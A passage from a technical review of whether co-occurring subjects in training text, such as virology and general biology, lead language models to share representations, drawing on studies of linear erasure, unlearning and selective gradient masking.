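| Keep only A + εB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| SPLICE | 1.225 | 0.10 | 0 |

On the shared documents, LEACE leaves a readout of 0.10, the average of g over the whole corpus, so the edited network's readout no longer indicates that these documents require general biology. Every virology document in this corpus also requires general biology, so g doesn't vary among those documents, and erasing all linear trace of v also erases g on them. SPLICE keeps the overall covariance with g, but only by overstating general biology on the 80 documents to make up for what it loses on the 20.

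These two rows are the same for every value of ε, including zero, so linear erasure would damage general biology just as much in a network whose neurons were perfectly modular. Adding the virology-only document eliminates the damage from deleting B, but under LEACE it raises the readout on the shared documents only from 0.10 to about 0.15. Correlation is therefore the better predictor of damage from linear erasure, while the empty corner is the better predictor of damage from deleting units. A link between co-occurrence and damage found using LEACE would not be evidence of whether co-occurrence had produced shared units.

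Linear erasure also removes more than a developer usually needs to remove. A passage that involves biology is more likely to involve virology, and LEACE has to remove that evidence even though it doesn't help anyone work with a virus. The edit that keeps A + εB removes the virology but leaves the evidence in place.

Holstege and colleagues prove that if a developer retrains a linear readout after the edit, without penalizing its weights, all methods that remove the same directions give identical predictions. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE matters when the readout stays fixed or is retrained with such a penalty. Holstege and colleagues note that retraining the last layer is typically not feasible for language models.

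Researchers who look for shared directions should check for both positive and negative overlap. In the example, the direction for virology points partly away from the direction for general biology, because A falls when virology is present. Prieto and colleagues instead found aligned directions for words that occur together. Their networks had fewer dimensions than words, so some overlap was unavoidable, whereas the networks in the theory have more neurons than they need and overlap only because it saves energy. Both accounts predict that co-occurrence leads to overlap, but a test for aligned directions alone would miss the kind in this example.

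### Filling in the table for a real corpus

To apply this to a real corpus, a researcher first has to decide what counts as virology and what counts as general biology. Rathi and Radford (2026) had to make a similar choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, when they trained models without medical knowledge while trying to preserve biology. They counted virology, immunology, pathology and medical genetics as medicine, but not non-medical genetics, biochemistry, public health or epidemiology. These choices change the counts. For example, a paper on how antibodies neutralise a virus might require both virology and general biology if immunology counts as biology, but only virology if immunology counts as virology.

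The next step is to label the text. Running a large language model on a whole corpus takes too much computing power, so researchers use one to label a sample and then train a small model to imitate it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a 140-million-parameter classifier this way and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last stage of training used 80,000 labels from a 405-billion-parameter model. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a similar effort on 23.6 billion documents, which took about 90,000 hours of GPU time.

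Existing labels can leave a cell empty even when some documents belong in it. Wettig and colleagues assign each page to one of 24 topics. If virology and general biology were two of the topics, no page could count as both. *Essential-Web v1.0* allows a second subject label where a document fits two, so its labels can fill the "both" cell. But its subjects form a hierarchy like a library catalogue's, in which algebra is part of mathematics and mathematics is part of science. If a researcher counted virology by a narrow label and biology by the broad label above it, every virology document would be a biology document by definition, and the virology-only cell would always be empty. It would be better to ask separately whether each text requires virology and whether it requires general biology that isn't virology.

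Labels also become less reliable as subjects become narrower. *Essential-Web v1.0* measures how well its labelling model agrees with two stronger models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On randomly chosen documents, agreement was 0.88 for broad subjects such as science, 0.81 for subjects such as mathematics and 0.64 for subjects such as algebra. Virology is probably at least as narrow as algebra. These figures also overstate reliability here, because two models count as agreeing if they share one label. They could disagree about every document's second label, which the "both" cell depends on, without lowering the score.

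Classification errors do the most harm in the cell with the fewest documents. In the first corpus, if a classifier missed the general biology in one of the 20 shared documents, that document would be wrongly counted as virology-only. This single mistake would change the forecast from mixed units to modular ones. Even the best token classifier that Rathi and Radford trained differed from their reference labels about 11% of the time. A person or a strong model should therefore read the documents assigned to a rare cell before anyone relies on the count.

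A small random sample can easily miss documents that require virology alone. If they make up one in a thousand documents, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. It is more efficient to find the virology documents first and then check which of them also require general biology. If 3,000 randomly chosen virology documents all required general biology, we could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of virology documents don't require it. In a corpus of billions of documents, that could still be thousands of documents.

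### Four scores

Once the table is filled in, a researcher can compute several scores from it. The correlation measures how strongly the subjects rise and fall together. The share of virology text that also uses general biology is easy to interpret and isn't affected by how much unrelated text the corpus contains. The count in the emptiest corner is the closest to the theorem. For a large corpus it should be reported as a share as well as a number, because real networks can ignore very rare examples. The fourth score, normalised multi-information, measures dependence of any kind. Dorrell and colleagues used it to compare datasets in their experiments. For two variables it is

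[H(g) + H(v) − H(g, v)] / [H(g) + H(v) − max(H(g), H(v))].

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is, and H(g, v) is the entropy of the pair. Entropy is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability of the value that occurs. The numerator is the information that each variable gives about the other. The denominator is the smaller of the two variables' entropies, which is the most information they could share. The score is 0 when the variables are independent and 1 when the less predictable variable completely determines the other.

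| Score | First corpus | With one virology-only document |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Virology documents that also require general biology | 100% | 95% |
| Documents in the emptiest corner | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised multi-information | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Cheapest network under perfect reconstruction | mixed | modular |

None of the three general measures shows that the best network has changed. A multi-information of 0.43 is not low, and another corpus with the same value could have an empty corner.

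Published scores of this type are not always comparable. Wettig and colleagues and *Essential-Web v1.0* divide by the average of the two entropies instead of the smaller one, which gives the two corpora scores of 0.23 and 0.21. These scores are much lower than those from dividing by the smaller entropy, because virology is much rarer than general biology and so has a much smaller entropy.

Wettig and colleagues also score single cells of a table using normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur by chance. If a combination has probability p and would have probability q by chance, the score is log(p/q) divided by log(1/p). It approaches −1 for a combination that never occurs. They applied it to the topics and formats of web pages. For the virology-only cell, it would rise from −1 in the first corpus to about −0.43 in the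 second. This makes it more useful here than an average over all the cells, though it doesn't show whether one document would have a negligible effect on a network.

### Documents, passages and tokens

The same text can give very different tables depending on the size of the pieces that are labelled. Suppose that each document in the first corpus has ten passages. In each biology-only document, five passages require general biology and five require neither subject. In each shared document, three passages require general biology only, three require virology only, one requires both and three require neither. The 10,000 passages then divide up as follows:

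| Passage requires | Number |
|---|---|
| Neither subject | 9,460 |
| General biology only | 460 |
| Virology only | 60 |
| Both | 20 |

Counting the same corpus by passage instead of by document changes the forecast from mixed units to modular ones, because the virology-only corner is no longer empty. Only a quarter of the virology passages also require general biology, compared with all of the virology documents. The correlation falls from 0.43 to 0.08, and normalised multi-information falls from 0.49 to 0.04.

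Real web text is as uneven as this example. Rathi and Radford measured what fraction of each document's tokens were medical in a large collection of educational web pages. About 77% of documents had at least one medical token, and 37% had more than a tenth. Their document classifier called 18% of documents medical, though only half the tokens in those documents were. The total number of medical documents in a table of medicine against biology would therefore depend heavily on which of these three standards was used.

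Studies of co-occurrence count it over different spans of text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) strips Wikipedia articles down to a list of nouns and counts pairs up to 16 positions apart, giving neighbouring nouns 16 times the weight of the most distant pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts two terms as co-occurring if they appear in the same training sequence. A sequence is the fixed length of text that a model processes at once during training, and long documents are often split across several. A document count would put two subjects at opposite ends of a long article in the "both" cell, even though the model may never process them in the same sequence.

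In the theory, an example is a single input that produces one set of activities, and the energy is averaged over examples. A transformer computes a new set of activities at each token, so the closest equivalent to an example is probably a token together with the text before it. We would then count how often predicting the next token requires virology, general biology or both. This is an inference, because the theory doesn't cover transformers, but it suggests that document counts overstate how often two subjects are needed at once.

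The labels would have to take context into account because, as Rathi and Radford point out, the word "virus" may concern virology or computer security. They labelled tokens using the features of a sparse autoencoder. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just its last word.

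Simpler labels, such as a short word list, may be enough to identify passages that require virology. Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to a model with 700 million parameters, using only 20 virology-related tokens to decide what to route. After they ablated the designated part and retrained the model on some virology text, loss was 0.182 higher on a set of texts about hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general educational text. The larger increase persisted when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so routing on those tokens had localized a much wider body of knowledge. But a list of virology words can't show whether a passage also requires general biology, and the table needs both labels.

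Training on a token that mentions a subject also does not necessarily improve capability in that subject. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, whereas the ideal filter would find the text that improves medical capability. Some text might improve it without containing any recognisable medicine. A researcher could count which subjects a token appears to involve, but the theory concerns what the network has to represent to predict that token.

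### More than one number per capability

The least realistic feature of the worked example is that it gives each capability a single number. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of web text for training medical models, found that a yes-or-no label couldn't capture how documents differed in relevance, and labelled each one along three axes. Subject labels can also be a poor guide to what a text teaches. *Essential-Web v1.0* found that only 61.9% of the documents in a dataset others had selected for its value in teaching mathematics had mathematics as their first or second subject. Many of the rest were about physics or economics.

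Grouping many skills under one label can hide an empty corner. Suppose the one virology-only document in the second corpus is a history of the campaign against smallpox. It fills the "virology" corner because it contains facts about a virus and no molecular biology. But the developer may want to remove detailed knowledge of how viruses enter cells and copy themselves, which still never occurs without general biology in this corpus. If that knowledge had its own variable, the corner would be empty again and the forecast would again be for mixed units. Adding more smallpox histories to separate virology from biology might therefore accomplish very little.

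It would also be a mistake to predict mixed units just because some corners are empty, since with enough variables some are bound to be. Dorrell and colleagues' result for variables with several dimensions guarantees modular units if every pattern of one capability found in the data appears with every pattern of the other. If virology and general biology each consisted of five yes-or-no skills, each would have up to 32 patterns, so there could be 1,024 combinations, and hardly any corpus would contain them all. The guarantee would then not apply, but the units could still be modular.

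## How co-occurrence in text affects what can be unlearned separately

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learning facts together makes them harder to unlearn separately. They taught language models the same invented facts either separately or mixed together in passages, then tried to make the models forget some facts and keep the rest. When the facts came mixed together, the models usually lost the facts they were meant to keep at about the same rate as those they were meant to forget.

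### Invented facts, separate and mixed

One of the two datasets contains 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 fictitious people. The other contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The researchers fine-tuned three existing models, Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B, meaning they continued the models' training on a small new dataset. The models are very unlikely to have learned these facts before fine-tuning, because the people don't exist.

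In the separate version, each fact has three short descriptions of its own. In the mixed version, each paragraph combines all the facts about one person and appears in three wordings. Every fact therefore appears in three wordings in both versions, but the other facts alongside it differ.

The forget set was a random selection of facts, 100 from the family dataset and 40 from the author dataset. A paragraph that contained a fact to forget usually contained many more facts to keep. The researchers unlearned the forget set with gradient ascent and with task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the change in the copy's weights from the original model's weights.

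Both methods used new descriptions of individual facts as the unlearning text, not the paragraphs. This text was the same however the models had learned the facts, so direct damage from it can't explain a difference between the two versions.

To score the results, Wu and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the correct completion of a fact's description, in wordings the model had not seen. They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and recorded the average probability for the forget set and for the retain set, each as a fraction of its starting value. They plotted the retain set's fraction against the forget set's and took the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both sets at the same rate, and an area of 1 would mean it could forget the forget set completely without losing any of the retain set.

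The table gives the range of scores across the two unlearning methods, each with either one or three descriptions per fact.

| Model and dataset | Separate facts | Facts mixed in a passage | Mixed, but whole passages removed | One sentence per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, families | 0.62–0.72 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Gemma2-2B, families | 0.63–0.67 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.57–0.61 |
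| Qwen3-4B, families | 0.62–0.71 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Llama2-7B, authors | 0.63–0.65 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.59–0.60 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, authors | 0.58–0.62 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.52–0.54 | not tested |

Separate facts scored about 0.6 or more, and mixed facts scored near 0.5. Wu and colleagues note one exception among the mixed facts, a score of 0.58 for gradient ascent on Llama2-7B with the author facts. Qwen3-4B also stayed a little above 0.5 on the family facts. But mixing lowered the score in all 20 comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.20.

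Training on the retained facts during unlearning didn't solve the problem. Gradient difference does this by lowering the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. With this method on Llama2-7B, separate facts scored about 0.64, and mixed facts scored between 0.47 and 0.56.

### Passages and sentences

Wu and colleagues also tested forget sets that follow the boundaries of the passages, as when someone asks a developer to remove everything about them. They removed all the facts about ten of the fictitious people or two of the authors. The scores improved in every case, although most remained below those for separate facts.

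The improvement nearly disappears on another of their measures. They unlearned family facts from Llama2-7B until the average probability of a correct completion fell to 0.1 on the forget set. The average on the retain set was then between 0.11 and 0.15, whether they had removed scattered facts or whole passages, so the model had also lost most of its other family facts.

Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph worked better. On the same measure, the retained average was between 0.18 and 0.26, at least as high as when the model had learned the facts separately. The area scores also improved substantially for Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B, but by only 0.01 to 0.04 for Qwen3-4B.

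Both kinds of paragraph contain all the facts about a person, so counting co-occurrence by passage would give the same result for each, but counting by sentence would distinguish them. This supports the earlier argument that document counts overstate how often a model needs two subjects at once. However, some of the improvement may come from the separate sentences being more similar than the denser paragraphs to the descriptions the researchers used for unlearning and testing.

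Wu and colleagues suggest that mixed wording makes a model learn the facts in a correlated way. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models trained on paraphrased biographies could store everything about a person in the internal representation of the person's name. Wu and colleagues did not look for this in their own models and leave the mechanism to future work. Their experiment therefore shows that co-occurrence in training text can cause collateral damage, but not that it does so through shared units.

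It is also an experiment on fine-tuning with facts, whereas the proposal concerns pretraining and capabilities. The models had already learned language from enormous corpora before the researchers showed them a small set of facts four to eight times. A fictitious person's birth year is a single item, unlike virology, which can appear in real documents with or without general biology. Wu and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to pretraining but lacked the computing power to check.

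### Memorized stories and random strings

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested the effect of removing neurons from language models trained on children's stories. They made the models memorize part of the text by repeating it. One dataset repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times each. The other repeated 100 stories with a string of random tokens attached to each. Both also included 20,000 stories that appeared once.

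The researchers then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text, switched those neurons off, and measured the loss on the memorized text and on new stories. One method, integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's output, was highly effective at removing the random strings and did little damage to new stories. It was less effective at removing the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories damaged performance on new stories more than removing random strings did. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, concluded that memorized sequences end up in specific neurons only when they are highly atypical.

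The random strings show why counting shared documents can mislead. Every string shared its document with an ordinary story, yet the strings were easier to remove than memorized stories. This is probably because knowing how stories work doesn't help a model predict random tokens, whereas a memorized story uses the same grammar, names and plots as other stories. Whether two pieces of text can be unlearned separately seems to depend on whether the model uses the same knowledge to predict both, which being in the same document doesn't guarantee.

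Ghosal and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer linear network that could store a memorized example either in directions that general patterns already used or in directions reserved for memorization. They proved that, under their assumptions, training does not reach the fully separate solution, because it favours small weights and reusing existing directions requires less weight. This is another reason to expect sharing, and it doesn't require units whose activity must stay above zero.

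Even neurons that learn from different text can become entangled. In another experiment, the researchers adapted gradient routing so that repeated stories updated only one group of neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. The model learned general language less well than a normal model. Removing the neurons for the repeated stories made it even worse at new stories, and the effect grew as training continued, because the remaining neurons had adapted to the presence of the removed ones. Similarly, in the worked example, deleting a neuron that responded only to virology harmed general biology because another part of the network relied on it.

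One training method lets every story update a shared group of neurons, but gives each repeated story some extra neurons that are inactive on other stories. Researchers tested it on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a general text corpus with some repeated children's stories. Switching off the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. The models still predicted new text as well as normally trained models. How much removal damages a model therefore depends on the training method as well as on the text.

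### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation of why co-occurrence would lead to sharing in the first place. Their networks, which reconstruct the list of words in a passage, squeeze a vocabulary of 10,000 common words into a few hundred numbers. Each word i has a direction wᵢ in the compressed space, and the network's estimate of whether the word is present is

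ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ).

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is interference from all the other words, and it is larger when their directions overlap with wᵢ.

When two words often occur together, a positive overlap between their directions in such a network adds evidence that is usually correct. Earlier work treated interference as noise because it assumed that features occur independently. For example, the network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

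Training favours this arrangement partly because it requires smaller weights. Giving each word its own strong signal takes a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of words. If the words vary together closely enough, the network can instead represent them with a smaller number of common patterns, and the total is then roughly the number of patterns. With 10,000 words and 1,000 patterns, it would be about a tenth as large. Weight decay therefore pushes the network to use the patterns, as does having few dimensions.

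Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument relies on a different saving, which is that a missing corner allows a smaller bias. That saving doesn't exist in Prieto and colleagues' networks, because the compressed numbers can be negative and aren't penalized for their size.

The two explanations can therefore lead to different predictions about the same corpus. Under the energy argument, the single virology-only document in the worked example could remove the reason to share, but it should barely change a network like those of Prieto and colleagues. Adding dimensions should also separate the words in their networks, because the words' directions stop overlapping as the number of dimensions approaches the number of words. Under the energy argument, units can stay mixed however many spare units the network has.

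Prieto and colleagues' equation implies that deleting the directions for the band members' surnames would hurt the reconstruction of "Beatles", since the network depends on such context to recognize the word. They did not test the removal of words. Features with overlapping directions can still be separable. In one network, no two months of the year had perpendicular directions, yet a new linear readout recovered which months were present, explaining 98% of the variation. A suitable edit might therefore remove one month and leave the others largely intact.

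Another of their experiments shows that features can share directions without any tendency to co-occur. They trained a network to report the relative direction of pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still learned common directions for the cities' map coordinates. Removing those directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 22%, and keeping only those directions gave 93%. The cities shared a representation because the task required the same calculation for all of them. Two scientific subjects that use the same reasoning might be similarly entangled, and counting how often they occur together would not reveal it.

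### Connected facts and what survives

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* uses counts of co-occurrence in text to predict which of the target facts survive unlearning. The researchers built a network of 1,296 characters, places and other entities from the Harry Potter books, linking those that appear in the same chapter. They built another of 1,550 entities from Wikipedia articles on US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They then scored each prompt based on the entities it names. An entity counts for more if the prompt repeats it, and its contribution shrinks by 15% for each link between it and the nearest central entity.

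In four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between a prompt's score and factual answers was between 0.39 and 0.51 before unlearning. It fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after unlearning with a method that trains a model to give generic continuations in place of the target facts. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text, the correlation became negative for every model on both subjects, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

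The researchers suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent disturbs those parameters repeatedly. Replacing the answers with generic text might leave the underlying associations largely in place. It is plausible that shared parameters lead to damage in this way, but the researchers did not measure which parameters the facts shared. They also measured damage among the facts to be forgotten, whereas a developer who wants to protect general biology knowledge needs to know about damage to the retain set.

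They present another experiment as evidence of causation, in which they rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities and checked that the meaning stayed similar. For example, they expanded a sentence about Ted Kennedy voting against a bill to name the bill and three other senators. Raising the score this way increased the rate of factual answers from 11% to 69% after unlearning with the generic-text method, but reduced it from 13% to 4% after unlearning with gradient ascent. Lowering the score had the opposite effects.

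This shows that naming more entities in a prompt changes what the model recalls. It doesn't show that co-occurrence in the training text caused the difference, because the researchers did not change that text. A prompt that names the bill also supplies information the original left out, so the rewritten prompts differ in more than their position in the network of entities.

The paper also trains a classifier to predict, before unlearning, which prompts will produce factual answers. Its best AUC is 0.834, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt with a factual answer above one without (chance is 0.5). Its inputs also include the unlearning method, the model size, and the subject and style of the prompt. A third of the 28,800 examples come from models before any unlearning. Those models recall more, which probably explains some of the classifier's success.

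Three related graph measures each scored only about 0.51 alone, although each correlates at 0.97 or more with the main score. The reversal may explain this, since a measure that predicts more recall under one method and less under another will look useless when the two methods' results are combined. A simpler classifier trained on one subject and tested on the other had an AUC of 0.69 for senators and 0.65 for Harry Potter, so a forecast of this kind loses much of its accuracy on a new subject.

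### Frequency as a rival predictor

Well-connected facts tend to be famous, so a score based on connections may partly measure how often the training text states a fact. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested how frequency affects unlearning. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn questions and answers about people from either the frequent or infrequent group.

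In the smallest model, unlearning people's employers by gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed sentences from the biographies instead, it still scored about 20 percentage points higher on the frequent group. Larger models showed the same difference between the groups and kept more of the biographical information after they stopped answering the questions. Training the models to say "I don't know" left almost all of this information intact for both groups.

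Unlearning reduced accuracy on questions about people outside the forget set by about 25%, but reduced accuracy at completing their biographies by only about 10%. The unlearning text consisted entirely of questions and answers, so unlearning seems to have damaged the model's general ability to answer questions more than its knowledge of these people. A forecast based on which facts occur together would miss this, because it would not account for the format that the forget set and the retained questions shared.

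Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a language model with a public pretraining corpus. They made the model unlearn capital cities, book authors and a mixture of other facts. For the same loss of performance on other tasks, the model forgot frequent facts less completely than infrequent ones. Removing frequent facts to a given degree therefore does more damage to other tasks, which makes frequency an alternative to co-occurrence as a predictor of entanglement.

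However, they measure frequency in OLMo by counting how often the subject and the answer appear within 200 tokens of each other, which is also a co-occurrence count. "China" and "Beijing" appear this close together about 28 million times in the corpus, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. This measures how often the text probably states a single fact, whereas the proposal concerns how often two capabilities appear together. A study comparing the two predictors would have to count these separately.

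Frequency can't easily explain the results in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, which found that well-connected facts survive gradient ascent worse than less connected ones. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts survive it better than infrequent ones, so if well-connected facts were simply frequent facts, they should have survived better too. The studies measure recall differently, so the conflict may not be real, but it is a reason to treat connection and frequency as separate variables.

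The experiments by Wu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the effects of co-occurrence and frequency. Giving only the facts in the forget set three wordings instead of one also triples how often they appear in the training data. This usually made them harder to unlearn, and lowered the area score by up to 0.07. Giving only the retained facts three wordings raised the score by up to 0.12. Mixing facts in passages, with the number of wordings held constant, lowered it by up to 0.20. Co-occurrence had the larger effect in these experiments, but a threefold change in frequency is small. In Krishnan and colleagues' tests on OLMo, the typical frequent fact was over a hundred times as common as the typical infrequent one.

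Frequency may help a developer remove virology while keeping general biology. Most text that requires detailed virology is specialized, while general biology appears in textbooks, news and encyclopedias. Both sets of experiments suggest that a rare target is easier to remove, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that frequent retained material is easier to protect. But those experiments varied the frequency of individual facts, and a subject that is rare overall can still contain very common facts.

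Similarity between texts is another alternative to co-occurrence as a predictor of the damage from unlearning. Su and colleagues found that the best single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the two sets of text. The closer the sets were, the greater the damage.

Subjects that often occur together also tend to use similar language, so a correlation between co-occurrence and damage across pairs of subjects could reflect similarity alone. Wu and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem because the separate and mixed versions contain the same facts. In a real corpus, virology and molecular biology share documents and vocabulary and also differ in frequency. A study of damage in pretrained models would have to find pairs of subjects that are equally similar and equally common but co-occur to different degrees,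 or change how often they co-occur and retrain the models.

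## Whether overlap inside the model causes the damage

If shared representations cause the damage that Wu and colleagues observed, removing the same capability from a model with less overlap should do less harm. Testing this requires changing the overlap while keeping the training text and the unlearning method the same. Wybitul and colleagues did this in 2026, but earlier evidence came mostly from comparing different forget sets.

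### Comparing forget sets in image classifiers

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied networks that sort photographs into classes. They measured overlap between the embeddings of the forget set and the retain set, taken from the last layer before the network chooses a class. Their score, which later work calls the variance entanglement score, is

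[spread(R) + spread(S)] / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²].

R is the retain set and S is the forget set, and their embeddings have means μ_R and μ_S. μ is the mean of all training images. Each spread is the average squared distance of a set's embeddings from that set's mean. The score is high when both sets are widely scattered and their means are close together.

To get forget sets with different scores, the researchers sorted the training images by their distance from the overall mean and took runs of 3,000 from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, the scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They judged each unlearned network by how closely its accuracy matched that of a network retrained without the forget set. Every unlearning algorithm did worse when the overlap was high. Algorithms that teach the network wrong labels for the forgotten images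 did especially badly, perhaps because a wrong label for one image also pulls similar images in the retain set towards the wrong class.

These forget sets contained different images, so they may have differed in more than overlap. Zhao and colleagues also found that most algorithms have more trouble with images the network has memorized. Networks tend to memorize atypical images, and an image's distance from the mean may reflect how typical it is. The score also has a weakness, because it compares only the means. Two sets in completely separate clusters would get an infinite score if their means coincided.

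### Training biology into a reserved part of the network

Shilov and colleagues developed the training method that later made a more direct test possible. Selective gradient masking is a form of gradient routing that reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every block of a transformer for the unwanted subject. With biology as that subject, it works as follows:

1. On text labelled as biology, the network makes its predictions normally and computes gradients, which specify how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The method then discards the gradients for everything outside the reserved part, so only the reserved part learns from the text.
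2. On text labelled as not biology, the method sets the reserved part to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. On text with no confident label, the whole network trains normally.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

The original version by Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the units' activations, which also altered the gradients that reached other parameters. Blocking gradients at the parameters avoids this and stops more of the unwanted text from influencing the rest of the network.

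Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, in which biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as not biology and left the rest unlabelled.

They expressed the results as a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They compared the method with the two filters described earlier and tested medicine, chemistry and earth science together as adjacent subjects.

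| Test articles | Selective gradient masking | Filter: biology only | Filter: biology and adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Adjacent subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the models trained for the same number of steps and so spent more of them on the remaining articles. At any given loss on the adjacent subjects, selective gradient masking gave a higher loss on biology than either filter. When the researchers removed articles on military subjects instead, the trade-offs were similar.

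The model with the 7% penalty had no units deleted. It never trained on the biology articles, yet it was worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, so biology articles must help teach these subjects. Some of the damage from removing biology may therefore come from losing what it contributes to other subjects, regardless of how the network stores it.

The larger penalty under selective gradient masking probably has another cause. Medical articles contain unlabelled biology, which the reserved part tends to absorb. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. If the same happens with biology, deleting the reserved part also deletes biology that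 the model learned from medical articles, so part of the rise in loss on those articles is an intended effect of the removal.

### The same text with different amounts of overlap

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to control overlap, without deleting the reserved part. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each. They trained one normally throughout and used masking on the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

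To check that this changed the overlap, they took 1,024 test examples each from biology, the adjacent subjects and everything else, and compared the model's final-layer activations, averaged over each example. Besides the score from Zhao and colleagues, they used two measures that compare whole distributions, which avoids the problem of coinciding means. On all three measures, the activations for biology moved further from those for the other subjects as the masked share of training increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models were closer to two groups of three than to an even gradation.

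The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while lowering the loss on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the model's weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the activations for biology text in one layer towards random directions while keeping the activations for other text close to their original values.

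They compared the damage at the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the normally trained model than in the models with the least overlap.

| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times | same order, but error ranges overlap |
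| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The adjacent subjects are the harder test because none of the methods trained on them during unlearning, so nothing protected them directly. The result for weighted gradient ascent is therefore encouraging for a developer worried about the subjects closest to the target. RMU did so little damage that the researchers could not tell whether the models differed. On the retain set under RMU, one model was an exception to the pattern, and masking for only the last 20% of training worked about as well as masking for 60% or more.

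Weight divergence regularization may have shown a weaker effect because it never uses the biology text. It disturbs the weights in general, so it benefits less from separating biology from everything else. Even on the retain set, the error ranges for this method overlap.

This is the best evidence so far that representational overlap causes collateral damage. The text, the unlearning methods and the division into subjects were the same for all six models, so none of these can explain the differences. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training procedure may have altered properties of the models other than overlap.

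One such property is where the models store biology. Selective gradient masking separates biology's representations from those of other subjects, but it also concentrates biology in a small reserved part of the model. Gradient ascent might do less damage simply because it can concentrate its changes there. The paper treats location and overlap as different properties, but this experiment can't fully separate their effects. It would help to test a model that stores biology in a few units but still represents it much like other subjects.

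The models also probably differed in how much biology they knew. Shilov and colleagues found that masking throughout training left their model with an 85% compute penalty on biology even before they deleted the reserved part. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses against its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may reflect a different amount of forgetting in a model that starts with a higher loss. Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds but trained only one model for each masking schedule. Chance differences in training could matter, because entanglement depended strongly on the random seed in the small networks of Michaud and colleagues.

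The more important limit for the proposal is that the training method set the overlap, so the experiment supports the claim that overlap leads to damage but does not test whether co-occurrence produces overlap. It also measures overlap in averaged activations rather than in individual neurons, and none of the unlearning methods deletes neurons. A count of mixed neurons might therefore predict damage less well, or only for some ways of removing a capability.

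### A lower bound for image generators

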